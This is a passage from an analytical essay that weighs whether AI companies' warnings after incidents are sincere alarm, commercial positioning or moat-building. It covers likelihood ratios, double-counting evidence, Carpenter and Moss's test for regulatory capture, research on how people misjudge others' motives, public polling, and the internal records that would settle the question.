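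OpenAI told Curi that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and don't treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many industry insiders said they expected a major event within six to 12 months, which suggests that the labs' public alarm is at least partly sincere.

Most of this sounds like the companies were preparing to be blamed, since the executives expected an attack on their industry rather than an opportunity to lead it. Airlines and chemical companies also rehearse disasters, and an AI company that expected one and didn't rehearse would be negligent.

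That explanation fits less well with Curi's report that executives knew regulation had no chance of passing at the time but wanted to shape the laws that leaders would turn to after the first catastrophe. The planning mainly involved "racing to educate members of Congress". Jack Clark had publicly recommended much the same thing a year earlier. Boin and his colleagues would call this crisis exploitation, even if the policy is good and its supporters are sincere.

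The planning would be evidence of moat-building only if the policy burdened competitors without making people safer, but the article doesn't report what the executives wanted the laws to contain. It mentions open-weight models only once in connection with the planning, as a reason Congress would find it hard to shut AI down, since people can already download so many of them. The article also relies on unnamed sources and quotes no internal documents, so readers can't tell whether all the companies had the same aim or only one did.

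The report also affects how to read the labs' September requests for regulation. If their executives privately thought that no regulation could pass, they risked little by asking for it, so the requests are weaker evidence of sincerity than they seemed. They are also weaker evidence of a plan to gain protection quickly, because the executives wouldn't have expected the law to pass.

Planning for blame and planning to exploit a crisis should produce different documents. A company that expects blame prepares shutdown procedures, lists of people to warn, and answers for a hearing. One that means to exploit the crisis also drafts legislation and decides whom it should cover. Even those drafts could be innocent if they matched what the company had already proposed in public. A draft would be suspicious if it restricted open-weight models far more than anything Anthropic or OpenAI had been willing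 to publish, and the company held it back until people were too frightened to argue about it.

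## Weigh the evidence together and avoid the common errors

The four checks produce very different kinds of findings, such as a misleading phrase in a press statement, a revenue threshold in a bill and a rumour about lobbying. People usually combine such findings by feel and let the most vivid one decide their conclusion. Combining them with arithmetic still involves guesses, but people have to write those guesses down, where others can object to them.

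### Likelihood ratios

The *likelihood ratio* of a finding is its probability if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if another is true:

ratio = P(finding if moat) / P(finding if ordinary reaction)

A ratio above 1 favours the moat explanation, and a ratio below 1 favours ordinary reaction. To combine several findings, a reader starts with the odds they would have given beforehand and multiplies them by each ratio. Odds of 1.5 to 1 equal a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60%.

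A lab can have several reasons for making a statement, so each explanation in this calculation means that the reason it gives was the main one. The example uses an invented lab and illustrative numbers, and it starts at even odds.

| Finding | Probability if moat | Probability if ordinary reaction | Ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab calls for regulation | 60% | 60% | 1 | 1 to 1 |
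| Its first statement on the incident had no policy request | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| It privately opposes a rule that it backs in public and that would burden it | 15% | 5% | 3 | 1.5 to 1 |

The call for regulation does not favor either explanation, although critics quote it more than any other finding. The private opposition provides most of the evidence that the lab wants regulation to protect it from competitors. A lab with that aim might praise a whole bill while trying to remove the one clause that would hurt it, and a lab that was simply frightened would have less reason to do so.

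The 60% answer depends heavily on the ratios chosen. Suppose nobody has seen the lobbyist's papers, and the only evidence of private opposition is an accusation by a politician whom the lab's president has spent money to defeat. He might make the accusation even if it were false. The claim about OpenAI and state audit bills is in roughly this position. If that lowers the ratio from 3 to 1.2, the odds fall to 0.6 to 1, or 37.5%, and the moat explanation becomes less likely than not. Someone unsure about both ratios could try a range for each, such as 0.3 to 0.8 for the silence and 1 to 5 for the opposition, which gives answers from 23% to 80%.

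The calculation also leaves out the commercial explanation, which predicts private opposition better than either of the others. If the lab mainly wanted sales or a good reputation, the three findings might have probabilities of 60%, 80% and 30%. With those figures and a starting probability of one third for each explanation, the moat explanation is still 1.5 times as likely as ordinary reaction, but its probability drops from 60% to 18%, and the commercial explanation rises to about 71%. Many arguments about the labs make the same mistake by treating a refutation of sincerity as proof of a moat.

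### Counting the same thing twice

A second finding should move the odds only by what it adds to the first. Wei and colleagues' claim about private opposition, for example, rests partly on Perrigo's report about OpenAI. A reader who tripled the odds for the study and tripled them again for the report would put the invented lab's odds at 4.5 to 1, or 82%, but would have counted some of the same documents twice.

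Findings can overlap even when they come from different sources. A company that opposes compulsory audits in one state will probably oppose them in the next, whatever its motive, so the second finding might warrant a likelihood ratio of 1.2 rather than 3. That would raise the odds from 1.5 to 1.8, a probability of about 64%.

The real findings need the same care. One cautious lawyer could explain why OpenAI's July statement left out embarrassing facts and contained no policy request. The requested rules would spare small firms but burden Chinese developers. The labs' statements are too few to reveal a pattern, and no private message about hurting rivals has surfaced. No one has a reliable likelihood ratio for any of these findings, and two fair-minded people's estimates could easily differ by a factor of three.

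### A stricter standard for capture

Even a high probability that a lab wanted a moat wouldn't show regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that others could argue against and show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
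- show that the industry intended the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

They set a high standard of proof because they thought scholars and journalists were diagnosing capture on weak evidence. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to come to share the railroads' views. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof that it did, but the letter proves only that Olney expected it. Jack Clark's remark about a crisis giving policymakers "air cover" could easily be misread in the same way.

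Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works for drugs or aviation, but Congress had passed no such statute for frontier AI models by the end of November 2026. Polls are a poor substitute, but better than nothing. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. By this measure, a testing law would bring policy closer to what the public wants. A critic could answer that voters are mistaken or that the labs frightened them into this view, but would have to support that claim.

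The charge against the labs mostly fails on the second requirement. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported in October that President Trump was still resisting a slowdown because of China, and there was no federal law for the labs to have shaped. California did drop the audits from SB 53, but alarm is an odd explanation for a weaker law.

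The labs have certainly lobbied, so the third requirement depends on intent. Carpenter and Moss want evidence that an industry "actively and knowingly" pushed regulation away from the public interest. An executive who sincerely thinks a rule protects people doesn't meet that test, even if he is wrong and his company gains a lot. Carpenter and Moss admit that they may miss real cases. A bad rule can ruin a start-up whether or not the lobbyist believed in it. Someone who cares mainly about a law's effects may therefore want to drop intent from the test, but should then criticize the law without accusing the labs of knowingly working against the public interest.

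Nvidia's campaign over chip exports comes closer to meeting the standard than any lab's use of an incident, because the company plainly wanted the policy change and got it. People still dispute whether selling those chips to China harms the public.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence makes a regulation worse but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or wholly replaced. So proof that Anthropic had shaped a testing law in its own favour wouldn't by itself be a reason to repeal the law.

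Industry influence can also have benefits. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* presents a mathematical model in which some lobbying only changes officials' preferences, while some also gives them useful information. The chance to influence officials can induce an industry to produce that information. Incident reports could work this way, since a lab that knew its disclosures would never affect policy would have one less reason to make them.

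### How well people judge motives

People tend to exaggerate how much self-interest drives others. In 1998 the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner published a set of experiments on this, including one about giving blood. The newsletter Experimental History reports what appear to be the figures from that experiment. Of the participants, 63% said they would give blood for free and 73% said they would for $15, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But they guessed that only 32% of their peers would give blood for free.

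Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, repeated two of the experiments with 800 people in the United States and 799 in Britain, following plans they had registered beforehand. Participants again overestimated the effect of payment, by 0.59 standard deviations in one country and 0.57 in the other. In the second experiment, they overestimated how much being a smoker affects someone's views on smoking policy by even more, 0.75 and 0.84 standard deviations.

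The blood-donation experiments compare guesses with what people said they would do, not with what they did. Far fewer than 63% of people give blood in a typical year, so the participants may have overstated their willingness to donate. They were also judging individuals and small sums, whereas a company exists largely to make money and its executives may own shares worth millions. The research is still a reason to distrust a strong first impression of greed when setting the starting odds. In the invented example, starting at 4 to 1 for a moat gives a final probability of 86%, compared with 60% from even odds.

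*Understanding the norm of self-interest* (Ylikoski, 2022) explains that Miller later described the belief in universal self-interest as a folk theory that sounds scientific. Miller also argued that people give selfish reasons for their own conduct because those reasons sound sensible. This makes private messages harder to interpret. An executive who tells colleagues that a safety rule would be good for business may be giving the reason that is easiest to say in a meeting.

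Another bias affects how people judge companies with mixed motives. In 2014 George Newman and Daylian Cain reported that observers thought worse of people who did good partly for gain than of people who acted purely for gain. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) replicated the effect. People are therefore likely to judge a lab that warns about AI while selling it more harshly than a chipmaker that never claimed to act for the public good.

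### What the public believes

Between 13 and 15 September 2026, the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults about AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half thought the leaders believed their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products look more powerful or important (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Landymore called the sceptics "a loud minority" in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

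Public First began interviewing the day after Amodei published his call for a slowdown, so its results may reflect an unusual week. The reported answers also treat sincere belief and marketing as alternatives. They are relevant to the commercial explanation, but they don't show how many people suspect the labs of wanting protection from competitors, or how many think the leaders are both sincere and selling something.

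People can believe that the labs are sincere without trusting them. In the Quinnipiac poll two weeks later, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found a similar split over Elon Musk in May. His warnings impressed many respondents, but most didn't trust him to manage the risk, and several remarked that he was building what he warned about. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that voters were also suspicious of leaders who say everything is fine.

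None of this is evidence about what the executives really think, since the respondents had no more access to private records than anyone else.

### Common errors

The most common error is to infer that people planned an outcome because they benefit from it. The Daily Wire summarised Jacob Coxon's television interviews as a "pitch" for government regulation, in an article whose title says that only a few people win from AI hysteria. Some people would gain from the rules Coxon wants, but he is unlikely to be one of them, because he gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's more general point that all regulation moves money around, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed".

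Coxon's resignation also shows the problem with treating a firm as if it had a single view. Coxon's post attacking Anthropic set off what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called an online panic, and four days later Amodei, who was running the company, published his essay. Counting both as "Anthropic's warnings" would wrongly suggest that the company frightened the public twice in a week. It is safer to ask who wrote a statement, who approved it and whether the writer still worked there.

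Some critics count both alarm and calm as evidence of scheming. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It* complains that after years of warning about catastrophe, AI companies are trying to win the public over with lobbying and "phony 'coalitions'". Both behaviours may deserve criticism, but they can't both be evidence for the same theory unless it predicted in advance when to expect each. Suppose a scheming lab would sound the alarm after 80% of incidents and a sincere one after 60%. Alarm then has a ratio of 80/60, or 1.33, in favour of scheming. But the scheming lab would stay calm after 20% of incidents and the sincere one after 40%, so calm has a ratio of 0.5 and must count as evidence against scheming.

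Defenders of the labs make a different mistake when they show that an executive is sincere and conclude that he has no strategy. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who thought the warnings were "part fundraising" and probably a little part ego, and Paul Keary of the consultancy Teneo, who said that some executives see them as real concern. Both men could be right. If Amodei believes that careful labs must stay at the frontier, he has good reason to plan how to pay for it, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. Similarly, the executives who privately expected an AI disaster within a year were working out which laws to have ready, presumably because they feared one.

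The last error is to reject a warning because of who gives it. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on focus groups of conservatives and liberals. In the first round, participants heard that catastrophe was worth worrying about because Musk, Altman and Amodei had said so. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In the second round, participants instead heard about the Hugging Face incident, which was new to most of them. Many were horrified and no longer saw warnings of future dangers as fearmongering.

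The conservatives were right that an interested party's word is weak evidence, and that a break-in the victim reported first is better evidence. But weak evidence should get a likelihood ratio close to 1. People who feel safer because Altman warned of a danger are using a ratio below 1, which assumes he is more likely to give the warning when the danger doesn't exist than when it does.

The test is limited because Engagious was looking for a message that would win support for guardrails, gave no sample size, and changed other parts of the script between rounds. Still, participants in the first round supported the proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. This matters for the moat explanation because a lab that wanted public support for rules may not have needed to frighten anyone.

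### The records that would help most

Several kinds of record could settle more than another year of public statements. Most of them probably exist.

| Record | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Dated drafts of incident statements, with each editor's name | Who added the warning about AI in general, and whether engineers wrote it in the first draft or policy staff put it in later |
| Written instructions to lobbyists and trade associations | Which clauses the company told them to defend, and which to trade away |
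| Staff estimates of whom a threshold would cover | Whether the writer treats harm to named rivals as a benefit, a cost or a side issue |
| Internal logs of all serious incidents | Which ones the company never publicised, and whether its own managers were at fault in those |
| Board papers on pauses and restricted releases | What directors expected a sacrifice to cost before the company announced it |
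| Briefings for sales staff and investors after an incident | Whether the company used the accident to sell the model |

The drafts may be the most useful evidence, because their dates show the order in which ideas came up. If the phrase "warning shot" in OpenAI's August account came from a security engineer who had spent a month reading the agents' messages, that would suggest ordinary alarm. It would look more like an attempt to influence regulation if the phrase first appeared in a comment from the policy team, next to a note about a committee hearing.

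The Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the state attorneys general can demand some of these papers from OpenAI, though lawyers probably edited nearly all of them, and those edits may be privileged. Shareholders in a Delaware company such as Anthropic can ask a court to let them inspect certain board records if they have a proper purpose. Investigators should request the same records from Meta and Nvidia, because a memo about burdening competitors would be weaker evidence if every company in the industry had written one.
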